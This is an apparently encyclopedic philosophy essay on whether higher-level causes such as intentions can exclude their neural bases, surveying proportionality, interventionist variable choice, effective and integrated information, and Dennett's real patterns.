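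In these examples, the right level depends on the effect. List and Menzies suggest that causes are usually about as coarse or fine as their effects. So the woman's intention may explain why she picked up the cup, while only her neurons can explain the exact path of her hand.

List and Menzies think that downwards exclusion is usual for higher-level causes, because people expect a causal claim to hold despite small changes in the circumstances. They use two examples from the philosopher David Lewis. In the first, someone is shot at point-blank range, which would kill him in almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a reference that gets one candidate a job, so another takes a post in a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say that it caused their deaths, because so many small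 changes would have broken the chain. Similarly, List and Menzies argue, psychologists would not normally say that an intention caused an action if a trivial change in the neurons would have prevented it.

That is evidence about when people are willing to call something a cause, and their standards vary. List and Menzies report that economists sometimes require a causal relation to hold regardless of what people know, while geneticists usually require it to hold across different environments. An observer's discipline can therefore affect which situations count, and so which level the cause is at.

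### Whether causing is producing

Kim would not have accepted Sophie as a counterexample. He held that a cause produces its effect, and that production is a stronger relation than dependence. On this view, the woman's actual neurons produced her reach for the cup, even though she would also have reached for it with slightly different neurons.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim referred to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who left the notion undefined. If production means that the cause guarantees the effect, the definition is too weak, because a man who takes contraceptive pills is guaranteed not to become pregnant even though the pills are not the reason. They add that randomised experiments test for difference-making, and that we need to know about difference-makers to control anything.

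The example of the pills refutes only one reading of "production". A physicalist could say instead that a cause passes energy to its effect. Neurons do this, but the pills pass no energy to a pregnancy that was never possible. This reading has trouble with absences, however. If a plant dies of thirst while its gardener is on holiday, the lack of water killed it, even though no energy passed from the missing water to the plant. Someone who insists on production can deny that absences are causes, but must then reject much of what gardeners and doctors say about causes.

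### Which possible situations are closest

The argument about the monkey assumes that if one exact neural state had been absent, another realising the same intention might have occurred instead. Weslake points out that nothing in Sophie's story supports the corresponding assumption about colours, since we are not told how the target came to be crimson. Had it not been crimson, it might not have been red at all. Weslake also claims that we would judge red to be the cause whether or not we stipulated that another shade of red would have replaced the crimson. If so, the judgement cannot rest on what would have replaced it.

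Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, turns this into a counterexample. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box, draw one at random and show it to Sophie. They draw the crimson disk, and she pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets both conditions, although it still seems superfluous. The same could be true of neural states. If the woman was so undecided that any change in her neurons would have left her without the intention to reach, her exact neural state also made a difference.

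List and Menzies could accept this result, since they hold that the answer varies from case to case. But the answer then depends on what the alternative happened to be, and the amount of detail in the cause no longer matters.

A second problem is how many situations count as closest. If only the actual situation did, the first condition would be trivial, because *F* and *G* are both present there. List and Menzies therefore allow several situations to tie. Jäger uses the example of a man waving for a taxi to show how much depends on the number of ties. If only situations almost identical to the actual one count, his intention to wave and his more specific intention to wave for a taxi both make a difference. If we add situations in which he waves to a friend instead, only the specific intention does. If we add others in which he means to hail the taxi but gets distracted, neither does. Jäger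 finds nothing in the theory that determines how many situations to include.

Ordinary speech does not seem to allow ties either. Suppose Anna bets Beth that the light would come on if she flicked the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth has to pay, even though the cable is brittle and the light could easily have stayed off. List and Menzies could avoid this objection by dropping "if" sentences and speaking directly of all relevantly similar situations, as they do in their informal statement of the definition, but they would still have to say which situations are relevant.

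Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, argues that downwards exclusion depends on tacitly treating neural states as related to intentions as shades are to red, a comparison Menzies rejected. Most shades close to crimson are also red, so a small change of shade usually leaves the target red, but nobody has shown that the neural states most similar to a given one usually realise the same intention. Kertész concludes that intentions could still exclude their neural bases as causes, but that this is rarer than List and Menzies think.

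Jäger's own remedy avoids the question of what would have replaced the crimson. A cause must be "required". To test whether crimson was required, we ask what would have happened if the target had been red without being crimson, even if no such target was available. Sophie would still have pecked, so crimson was not required. A cause must also be "enough", meaning that no more specific version of it was required. Together, these conditions imply that a property and its realiser never both cause the same effect. If the intention is enough, the neural state, which is more specific, is not required and so is not a cause. Kim's exclusion principle then holds for difference-making, but it can favour intentions, because some physical effects would have higher-level causes and no microphysical ones.

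The remedy makes causes more complicated. The target's being red is not enough to make Sophie peck, because she also has to be able to move, and the target has to be within reach and well lit. Jäger accepts that a full cause will be a long conjunction of such facts. The woman's intention would then be one part of what caused her to reach, along with a working arm and a cup within range.

### Causes and good explanations

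Another response is to allow causes at both levels. Weslake notes that List and Menzies require every relevant alternative to the cause to change the effect, whereas the leading theories that define causation by interventions require only that some alternative would. The two requirements are equivalent when a variable has two values but can differ when it has more. Suppose that a plant dies if it gets no water or too much, and lives if it gets a moderate amount. It gets none and dies. Lack of water killed it, but this doesn't meet List and Menzies's requirement, because too much water would also have killed it. They would have to say that getting either no water or too much caused the death.

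If something counts as a cause whenever at least one alternative to it would have prevented the effect, then crimson and red both caused Sophie to peck, since she would have ignored a blue target. Likewise, the monkey's intention and its exact neural state both caused it to reach, and neither excludes the other. Weslake says we prefer "red" because it gives a better explanation. It tells us more about when Sophie would peck, applies to more situations, and would have remained true if the target had been a different shade of red.

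Everyday causal claims support this more relaxed standard. We say that the doorbell woke the baby, although any loud noise would have done so. List and Menzies could answer that without the doorbell there would have been silence, but they did not specify what would have replaced the crimson target. Cases with a backup are harder for them. Suppose that a girl throws a stone through a window while her brother stands ready to throw one if she doesn't. The window would have broken without her throw, so her throw fails the second condition, yet she obviously broke the window. List and Menzies set such cases aside. That is reasonable in a paper about exclusion, but an account of agents has to let us identify which child broke the window.

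Weslake's view also preserves the principle that every event with a cause has a physical cause. List and Menzies can accept Kim's closure premise, which is about sufficient causes. But if the intention excludes the neural state, they have to give up this principle, at least if "physical" refers to exact states. They could soften this by counting average firing rates as physical, though in the monkey's case that brings back the neural rival to the intention.

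Weslake's objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that neurons do not cause actions. The claim about intentions is less vulnerable to them, because an intention that makes a difference in List and Menzies's demanding sense also makes one in the weaker sense. On Weslake's view, the higher level is privileged only in that it explains some effects better, and claims about neurons remain true.

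### Settling the matter system by system

Kim thought the exclusion principle was true because of what its words mean, and many of his critics also thought that philosophical argument alone could settle it. If List and Menzies are right, the principle holds for some systems and fails for others, and only evidence can show which. To find out whether the woman's intention or her exact neural state caused her to reach, we would have to know what she would have done with the same intention and slightly different neurons. *My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies 2017) applies the same approach to the argument that people are not free because their brains cause their actions. That argument works only if the brain state, rather than the intention, made the difference.

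The difference-making test does not identify agents by itself. By its standard, a thermostat's boiler lights because the room is below 20 degrees, not because it is exactly 18.3, but that is no reason to think the thermostat wants anything. The test can also select only among variables that someone has already listed, and deciding which to list is contentious.

Proportionality can affect where we draw an agent's boundary as well as how finely we describe the agent. Many philosophers think that what a person wants depends partly on her surroundings. On a planet where some other liquid filled the rivers, her exact double would want that liquid and would reach for it with the same movement. One could object that the internal state she shares with her double, rather than her desire for water, causes the movement. Yablo replies that proportionality compares a cause only with less specific versions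 of itself, as red is a less specific version of crimson, and that a desire for water need not include a complete internal state. If any rival could disqualify a cause, hardly any causes would survive. Yablo calculates that if each comparison were a coin toss, there would be a 56% chance that two rivals would both be disqualified, and a 98% chance that five would all be.

Sometimes the better cause extends outside the body. Yablo suggests that when a fielder catches a ball, we should credit the catch to her seeing the ball, not just to an inner experience as of a ball in a certain place. Someone who sees the ball can track it as it moves, and the catch depends on that.

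## Whether causal criteria can pick out one level

A causal criterion can pick out one level of description only if it eliminates badly chosen variables. The philosopher James Woodward has proposed a criterion that might do this. Other researchers calculate how much causal information each description of a system contains and choose the description with the most.

### Woodward's condition on variables

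Woodward holds that one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second, and he counts anything that can take at least two values as a variable. The colour of a target, the firing of a neuron and an intention all qualify, so the theory by itself favours no level. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that Woodward's original standard for explanations even counted against higher levels, because the best explanation was the one that answered the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and more detailed explanations answer more of them.

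In 2010 Woodward added a condition to correct this, adapting Yablo's idea of proportionality. A well-chosen cause variable lets us work out accurately when the effect would take each of its possible states, and it makes no distinctions that are irrelevant to the effect. For Yablo's pigeon, "red or not red" meets the condition, but "scarlet or not scarlet" does not. A variable with a value for every shade predicts the pecking correctly but makes irrelevant distinctions, such as that between scarlet and crimson. Unlike List and Menzies, Woodward uses proportionality to rank explanations that may all be true.

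Proportionality applies only when two explanations describe the same cause more coarsely or more finely, which is only part of what people mean by a "higher level". It doesn't cover the choice between saying that a driver pressed the pedal and the car sped up, and also describing what each engine part did in between. Franklin-Hall notes that by Woodward's standard the account with the engine parts is always better, since it also covers what would have happened if a part had failed. So even if "she intended to reach" is neither too coarse nor too fine, an account of how the intention works through her nerves and muscles could still be the better explanation.

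### Three explanations of one peck

Franklin-Hall argues that the condition cannot even settle the grain. In Woodward's framework, an explanation gives the actual value of the cause variable and at least one alternative value. She compares three explanations of a single peck at a scarlet target:

1. The target was scarlet rather than cyan.
2. The target was red rather than not red.
3. The target was red, or the pigeon got food, or someone tickled its chin, or someone electrically stimulated its cerebellum, rather than none of these.

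"Scarlet rather than cyan" passes Woodward's test because changing the target from scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking, and the variable has no other values that could be misleading or redundant. We can construct a variable that passes for any effect by describing the cause in as much detail as we like and pairing it with one equally detailed alternative that would have prevented the effect. For example, when a woman reaches for a cup, we can pair her exact neural state with one exact state in which she would have kept still. This pair also passes, so the test gives us no reason to prefer her intention as the cause.

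An obvious repair is to require the variable's values to cover every way the effect, or its absence, could have come about. Franklin-Hall suspects that defenders of proportionality have this in mind without stating it. The requirement eliminates "scarlet rather than cyan", but it also ranks the long list above "red", because the list covers more of the ways to make a pigeon peck. Similarly, an ecologist could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by saying that the foxes had multiplied. The better explanation would be that the foxes had multiplied, a flood had occurred, hunters had come, the rabbits had caught influenza, or an earthquake had collapsed their warrens.

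No scientist explains things this way, and it works especially badly for actions. The best explanation of the woman's reaching would be that either she intended to reach, or a surgeon stimulated her motor cortex, or somebody pulled her arm. That explanation does not distinguish what she did from what happened to her.

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could favor the less abstract variable "red" over a longer list of causes that includes food and tickling. A causal relation is stable if it would survive many changes in background conditions. "Red" needs only good light and a working pathway from the pigeon's eye to its brain. The longer list is less stable because it also needs the conditions under which food and tickling cause pecking. But Woodward's theory does not forbid building the background conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light with a working visual pathway,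 or food with enough air to carry the smell", continued until it covers every total situation in which the pigeon would peck. No change in background conditions could then disrupt the relation. This variable meets all the standards perfectly but reveals almost nothing about why the pigeon pecked.

She concludes that the variables need limits. One option is to admit only "natural" properties, but this requires the kind of metaphysics that Woodward wants to avoid. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that we can already manipulate. We can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, so this option would favour psychological variables. But that preference could weaken as electrodes improve, even if nothing about the people changed.

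### Attempts to restrict the variables

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, requires a variable's values to be exhaustive, so that the target must have at least one of them, and exclusive, so that it can have at most one. A paint chip could be beige, so "scarlet or cyan" is not exhaustive, while "red or not red" is. Both requirements depend on which possibilities matter in the context. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, then "scarlet or cyan" is exhaustive.

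McDonald also holds that things that can occur together belong in separate variables. This seems to rule out the long list, since someone can tickle a pigeon while it looks at a red target. But the list technically meets the requirement, because "at least one of these" and "none of these" exclude each other.

The larger problem is that the right grain now depends on what people take for granted. McDonald accepts this and uses it to defend everyday claims. "Drinking hemlock killed Socrates" is proportional if we assume that he would not otherwise have eaten the leaves or taken some other poison. But two observers who make different assumptions can choose different grains for the same cause. A physiologist considering only two exact neural states could correctly choose one of them as the cause of the woman's reaching, and a friend considering everything she might have done could correctly choose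 her intention.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, tries to avoid this dependence. He starts from Woodward's view that explanations identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. If we know that the pigeon pecked because the target was red rather than not red, we can infer that a cyan target would have prevented the peck. So "red" includes all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. The long list lacks some of the information in "red", because it allows that a tickle might have been responsible, and so we cannot infer from it alone that changing the colour would have prevented the peck. Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as an improvement only when the added circumstances are incompatible with those already there, as crimson is with scarlet but a tickle is not with red.

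As Blanchard acknowledges, this stops proportionality from favouring the long list but does not make "red" the better explanation, so he adds a principle of specificity. The long list implies that someone might have prevented the peck by withholding food or by not tickling the pigeon. Nobody was feeding or tickling it, so neither would have made a difference, and an explanation that leaves out food and tickling is better.

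The principle may favour too much detail when applied to minds. Suppose either of two groups of neurons can sustain the woman's intention to reach, and only the first group was active on this occasion. "She intended to reach" is then true exactly when the first group or the second is active. Silencing the first group would have prevented her reaching, while silencing the second would have changed nothing. By Blanchard's principle, the activity of the first group explains her reaching better than her intention does. Blanchard could reply that an intention is more than a list of its possible neural bases, but he would need a reason from outside the principle. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, reports a related objection that, without a more metaphysical ingredient, Blanchard's criterion threatens to treat many ordinary causes as mere lists.

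Another approach comes from machine vision, where engineers want to reduce millions of possible images to the few differences that affect some behaviour, such as whether a car stops. They can group two images together exactly when showing either one would have the same effect on the behaviour, or the same probability of it. Each group then has a determinate effect, whichever of its images is shown. The best variable is the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects. "Not scarlet" is too coarse for the pigeon, because crimson makes it peck and cyan does not. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is finer than necessary. "Red rather than not red" has the right coarseness, and it is also the most informative, because it implies the corresponding claims about scarlet and cyan, crimson and amber, and every other pair of a red and a non-red shade.

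This works only if we have already decided which states to group. If we group the colours of targets, we get "red". If we group whole situations, including any food, tickling and electrodes, the coarsest grouping with determinate effects is Franklin-Hall's monstrous variable, which separates every situation in which the pigeon would peck from all the rest.

We may also credit a property that merely accompanies the real cause. The survey gives the example of a coin's value. A coin worth a different amount would probably have a different size or shape, and so would make a different sound when it hit the floor, but its value does not produce the sound. We could show this by changing the coin's legal value and dropping it again. If an intention supervenes on neurons, we cannot run a parallel experiment, because nobody could change the intention without changing the neurons.

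### Permission to use the higher level

Woodward later dropped the demand that a cause variable make no irrelevant distinctions. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had objected to it with a case like that of the plant that dies from either too little water or too much. In such a case, naming the value that actually occurred is a good explanation. On Woodward's revised view, one choice of variables is better than another if it captures more of the ways an effect depends on its causes, without implying any dependence that does not exist.

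"Scarlet rather than cyan" does badly by this standard because it leaves out every other colour. The long list does worse than separate variables for colour, food and tickling, because separate variables let us work out that a blindfold would stop red targets from having any effect but would leave tickling as effective as before.

However, the exact shade now does as well as "red" if we add a rule saying which shades lead to pecking. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, makes this point with a 32-pound picture that falls off a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. We could say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, or we could give its exact weight and add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Both explanations describe the same dependence. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps him work out the cost of shipping the picture and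 whether he can lift it.

In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees that the exact weight does equally well, but stresses that we often don't need such detail. For example, if we hold the temperature and volume of a thin gas fixed, rearranging its molecules makes almost no difference to its pressure. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Where it holds, we can use the coarse variables but don't have to, so the higher level is no worse than the lower one, but not necessarily better.

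Conditional irrelevance is also harder to establish for people than for gases. Two women may have the same intention to reach for a cup, but one has a tremor and knocks it over. Woodward thinks facts about the nervous system probably matter to much of psychology, even once we know all the psychological facts. If so, the best explanation of what people do will often combine the neural and psychological levels.

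### Whether the choice is relative to the knower

Under the revised condition, an explanation in terms of fundamental physics seems to do best, since it would leave out nothing that the effect depends on. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Woodward's answer that such explanations are never available in practice, because we never know the exact physical state of a system or even the exact physical laws. Among the explanations we can give, the best are always at a higher level.

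Explanations that someone can give matter because knowing that a theory contains an explanation is not the same as having it. In the 1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Other physicists won a Nobel Prize for working out how it comes about.

Still, Woodward's answer makes the choice of level depend partly on what the knower can work out. Dennett's Martians, who calculate particle by particle, have the physical explanation of the woman's reaching, so its unavailability to us gives them no reason to prefer an explanation by her intention. But where conditional irrelevance holds, even the Martians would lose nothing by using the coarse variables, because the irrelevance is a fact about the system, whoever studies it. So the justification for using a higher level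 can be objective, even though our preference for that level depends on what we can know. Where the lower-level detail does matter, the Martians would have the better explanation, and we would use the coarse one because theirs is unavailable to us.

People also discard detail that does make a difference. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, imagine that one brand of cigarettes is slightly more likely than others to cause lung cancer. Woodward's condition then favours a variable that records the brand. But someone who only wants to avoid cancer will not smoke at all, so she has no use for knowing the brand. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest measuring how much she would pay to know the finer details before acting. If she would pay nothing, the coarser variable is good enough for her, though it might not be for a cigarette manufacturer.

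Woodward replies that the gas case differs because the coarse description loses almost nothing, whatever anyone's goals are. He finds it plausible that people often give up information for simplicity or less effort, and he doubts that there is a single correct way to do this. Interests may therefore have little influence on the choice of grain for gases, but they are likely to have more for people, whose behaviour depends on countless details that we routinely ignore.

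Woodward's discussion with Hitchcock suggests one way to favour a whole level. The right grain often varies with the effect, as List and Menzies suggest, but temperature, pressure and volume each depend on the others at the same grain. Woodward therefore proposes judging families of variables instead of single causes. Beliefs, desires and actions could be such a family, if people's actions depend on their beliefs and desires and their later beliefs depend on what they did. To show this, psychologists would have to find that neural details add little to explaining any of these variables once the others are known, which is a stronger result than finding that one intention has the right grain for one movement.

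### Measuring proportionality in bits

Some philosophers have tried to make these comparisons exact by using information theory. The entropy *H* of a variable is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify its value. The mutual information *I* between a cause *C* and an effect *E* is the number of bits that we learn about one from the other. To exclude correlations that are due to other causes, we calculate it for interventions on *C*. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, adopt these measures, among others:

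proportionality = I(C; E) / H(C, E)

specificity of the cause = I(C; E) / H(E)

Proportionality is 1 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect and vice versa. Specificity of the cause is 1 when knowing the cause removes all uncertainty about the effect.

Suppose the pigeon sees four shades equally often: scarlet, crimson, cyan and olive. Identifying the shade takes two bits, and saying whether the pigeon pecks takes one. The shade determines whether the pigeon pecks, so the shade and the pecking share one bit. The proportionality of the exact shade is therefore 1/2, while that of "red or not red" is 1. Both have a specificity of 1. "Red or not red" takes fewer bits than the exact shade, but it gives us no more control over the pigeon.

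Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous, and that specificity is much more informative. But if a higher-level variable supervenes on a lower-level one, and the effect depends on the higher level only through the lower, then the higher-level variable cannot have greater specificity, because it cannot contain more information about the effect. At best the two are equal, as they are for the pigeon. This assumes the same probabilities at both levels. Gebharter and Eronen use the frequencies with which the states actually occur.

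### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reached an apparently opposite result. In a 2013 paper with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, and in a 2017 paper of his own, he argued that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the fine one on which it supervenes. His measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the present state to each possible value equally often.

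One of his examples has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always stays where it is. If we set each state equally often, all eight are also equally likely to come next, so our uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing which state we set leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty in seven cases out of eight, and none in the other. The effective information is

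3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

We can now merge the first seven states into one, called A, and call the eighth B. Each always leads to itself. If we set A and B equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and knowing which we set removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase in effective information causal emergence. It occurs here because the seven states behave identically, so the finer description mostly records noise.

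But merging the states also changed the experiment. At the fine level, the experimenter puts the system into one of the seven shuffling states seven times out of eight. At the coarse level, this happens only half the time. If we set A seven times out of eight and B once, the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits. If instead we go back to the eight states, choose the eighth half the time and divide the other half equally among the first seven, the fine description gives

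2.40 − 1.40 = 1 bit.

The entire gain comes from the change in how often we set each state.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a broader version of this objection in 2022. They argued that the uniform distribution is extraneous to the system under study. They also objected to how Hoel averages over merged states. If we merge two states with different effects into a single state A, setting the system to A has no definite result, because the result depends on which of the two original states we choose. A causal abstraction, meaning a higher-level causal model whose predictions about interventions match those of a lower-level one, should not hide such differences. The eight-state example doesn't have this problem, because the seven merged states all have the same effect, but Hoel's measure can also favour merging states with different effects.

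Hoel can reply that causal structure should not depend on how often a system visits its states. A light switch controls the lamp just as well if nobody ever touches it, and an experimenter who tests every setting equally often avoids mistaking a rarely used switch for a weak one. In the 2017 paper he also compared a system to a communication channel and a coarse description to a good code. A channel has a fixed capacity, but a sender needs a good code to make full use of it.

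The comparison weakens the claim that the higher level has more causal power, because both descriptions in the example have the same capacity of 1 bit. The coarse description reaches it when we try its states equally often, and the fine one only when we try the eighth state more often than the others. This makes the coarse description more convenient for an experimenter, but it does not mean that merging the states created any influence that the eight states lacked.

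In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which treats a system's levels as slices of a single larger object and calculates what each level adds to the system's causal workings. A computer might have some of its causal workings at the level of its circuits and others at the level of its operating system. This may be a better account of complex systems, but it no longer picks out one level. To decide whether something is an agent, we would still need a reason to consult some contributing levels and not others.

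### Integrated information and the boundaries of agents

Integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, does include a rule for selecting a single level. Its main measure, Φ (phi), is how much more a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states than they would if the system were cut into separate pieces. A researcher can in principle calculate Φ for every set of parts at every grain and select the combination with the highest value. That would settle both the boundary and the grain, which neither proportionality nor effective information is meant to do.

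Albantakis and her colleagues applied this to agents in a 2020 paper, *A Macro Agent and Its Actions*. They argued that an agent needs a border between itself and its environment, and that biological agents are large-scale systems that act on their surroundings. They analysed a simulated agent with a small artificial neural network and found that its integrated information was greatest at a coarse level of description. They also used the theory's causal principles to trace the causes of the agent's actions. If they are right, the agent's causal structure determines both its boundary and its level, so an observer does not have to choose them.

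The observer's choices still matter to some extent, however. Standard calculations of Φ also give equal weight to a system's possible states, so a version of Eberhardt and Lee's objection applies here too. The calculations also quickly become impractical as a system grows, because there are so many ways to divide it. Nobody can calculate whether Φ in a human brain is highest for neurons, groups of neurons or something else.

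Integration is also different from agency. A network whose signals travel in only one direction has a Φ of zero, even if it behaves exactly like a network with feedback loops. Defenders of the theory accept this because they are interested in what a system does to itself. Anyone who identifies agents by what they do in the world will find it strange to call only one of these networks an agent. Some simple grids of logic gates, meanwhile, have a high Φ although nothing they do serves a goal. They would fail Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent's activity be subject to a norm.

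## The view that agents are real patterns

The causal criteria compare variables that somebody has already chosen and do not explain when a variable counts as a belief or a goal. Dennett starts from beliefs and goals. We treat each other as believers because this lets us predict each other, which can work only if the world contains some order for us to exploit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked when such order is real and when it is merely apparent.

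He distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Suppose you are playing against a chess computer. From the physical stance, you would work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you would assume that it works as its makers intended and predict the move its program specifies. From the intentional stance, you would treat it as a rational agent that knows the rules and wants to win, and expect it to take the queen you left undefended. Each stance takes less work than the one before, but its predictions are more likely to be wrong.

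### Bars and noise

Dennett's first example of a pattern is much simpler than a belief. He printed six "frames", each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. He then added random noise, which turned some of the dots the wrong colour. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons 2019) recreates the frames and gives the noise as ranging from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F, with 25% in frames A and C. At 50% nobody can see the squares, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

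Dennett decides whether the bars are really there in a noisy frame by imagining sending the frame to someone else. The sender could use what Dennett calls the bit map, a list of the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can specify it. Dennett accordingly counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description has to belong to a general system, because otherwise any frame could be described briefly by calling it "F". A system with a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames would need names as long as the bit map.

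For the noisy frames, a sender can state the rule for the bars and then identify the dots that break it. If each dot has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the most efficient code for the errors takes an average of

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The sender could instead give the position of each wrong dot, which takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits per error. The two methods have very different costs:

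| Noise | Most efficient code | List of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 bits | 88 bits |
| 10% | 422 bits | 883 bits |
| 25% | 730 bits | 2,208 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits | 4,416 bits |

The rule itself adds a few more bits. Dennett describes frame D by listing the positions of its errors ("dots 57, 88"), which works well for that frame. But if listing positions were the only way to identify errors, frame A would contain no real pattern, because its list is more than twice as long as the bit map. The list is longer than necessary because it also records an arbitrary order for the 225 errors, which takes about 1,400 bits. The efficient code omits the order and is 170 bits shorter than the bit map, so the bars in frame A are a real pattern.

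Failing to find a short description therefore never proves there is no pattern. Even frame F may have one, because its noise came from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same output whenever it starts from the same number. If that program is short enough, it describes frame F in fewer than 900 bits, and the frame has a real pattern that nobody could see by looking. Dennett is uneasy about this sort of case, because he also thinks "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction.

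He does accept that a particular observer can miss a pattern. If we cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a hexadecimal digit, the result would look random to us, but the bars would be as real as before. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss.

The presence of a pattern is also a matter of degree. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six chequerboard images, each noisier than the last. Each image was 65 KB before compression, and the compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

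### Jones and Brown

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Jones sees the bars and treats every exception as noise. Brown finds some order in the exceptions, so his rule is more complicated but fails for only 5% of the dots. Both bet on the colour of the next dot, and both allow for their own error rate when they accept odds. Brown says his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones answers that his own is easier to calculate, that he can make more bets with it, and that he would be broke if it were an illusion. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong.

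They can be ranked, however. Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability* that a description can have one part for the regularity and another for the noise, and that the best such description is essentially as short as the shortest possible program. Suppose that Jones's rule fails for 25% of 900 dots. Specifying his errors then takes 730 bits and specifying Brown's takes 258, so Brown's full description is shorter if his rule is less than 472 bits longer than Jones's. With 9,000 dots, the limit would be 4,720 bits. The comparison doesn't depend on either man's interests, and with enough data the rule with fewer errors gives the shorter description.

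But as Jones pointed out, length in bits does not measure effort. Dennett notes that animals face the same trade-off. Some birds track insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists also make this trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics for a job that doesn't need Einstein's.

### The Game of Life

Dennett next considers the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

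This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly. Yet people who watch the grid soon talk about larger things. Five cells can form a "glider", which regains its shape after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. No cell ever moves, so motion appears only in the coarser description. Predictions about gliders can fail, because stray debris can break one.

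In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess against itself. Dennett bases his estimate of its size on the writer William Poundstone's calculation that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells one millimetre across, such a machine would fill a screen three kilometres wide. An observer could predict the chess computer's behaviour cell by cell, or by treating it as a computer running its program, or by treating it as a chess player trying to achieve checkmate.

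Listing the cells at a single tick would take 10¹³ bits, more than a terabyte. Picking out one chess move from 30 legal ones takes about 5 bits. Dennett remarks elsewhere in the paper that an observer using the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about 90% of a player's legal moves. That provides log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per move, and the observer gets them by thinking a little about chess instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

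However, this reduces the calculation needed, not the length of the description. The cells at the first tick and Conway's rule determine everything that follows, so together they are already a very short description of the machine's whole history. Adding that the machine wants checkmate does not shorten it. Dennett's official criterion is the number of bits in a description, but his most impressive example depends on the number of steps in a calculation.

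He also claims that finding a predictive pattern of this sort means finding a causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its lettering. The example is persuasive because we could intervene on the sign. Prediction alone would not establish a causal power, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

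### Five views of belief

Dennett uses the frames to compare his own view of beliefs with those of four other philosophers. He thinks all five agree that everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts people's behavior very well, but disagree about why.

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. In his view, we see these structures through a layer of noise when we use everyday psychology, and someone who could read the brain's code would see them more clearly. The six frames fit this view, because a program made perfect bars and then added noise. But Dennett made similar-looking frames by almost the reverse process. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced positions, which produced blurred bands. He then repeatedly placed a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the frame and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. This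 produced fairly sharp edges where there had been none. Beliefs may likewise seem sharply defined because we report them in separate words, while the processes in the brain are nothing like sentences.

Brons compares the noise in Dennett's analogy to the hiss on a sound recording, which is there from the start. On this comparison, the clean pattern is an idealisation that never existed on its own. Fodor would need evidence from the brain, not just the success of everyday psychology, to show that the pattern existed on its own.

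Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find patterns so much better than beliefs that people would stop using the word "belief", except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agrees that a fine enough description would predict more, but he doubts that anyone would accept the extra work, and he calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this is unfair because Churchland wanted a complete explanation, and by that standard convenience does not excuse noise. Champagne instead objects that no science meets the standard. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws, which compress the planets' positions and leave out a great deal, rather than storing every position.

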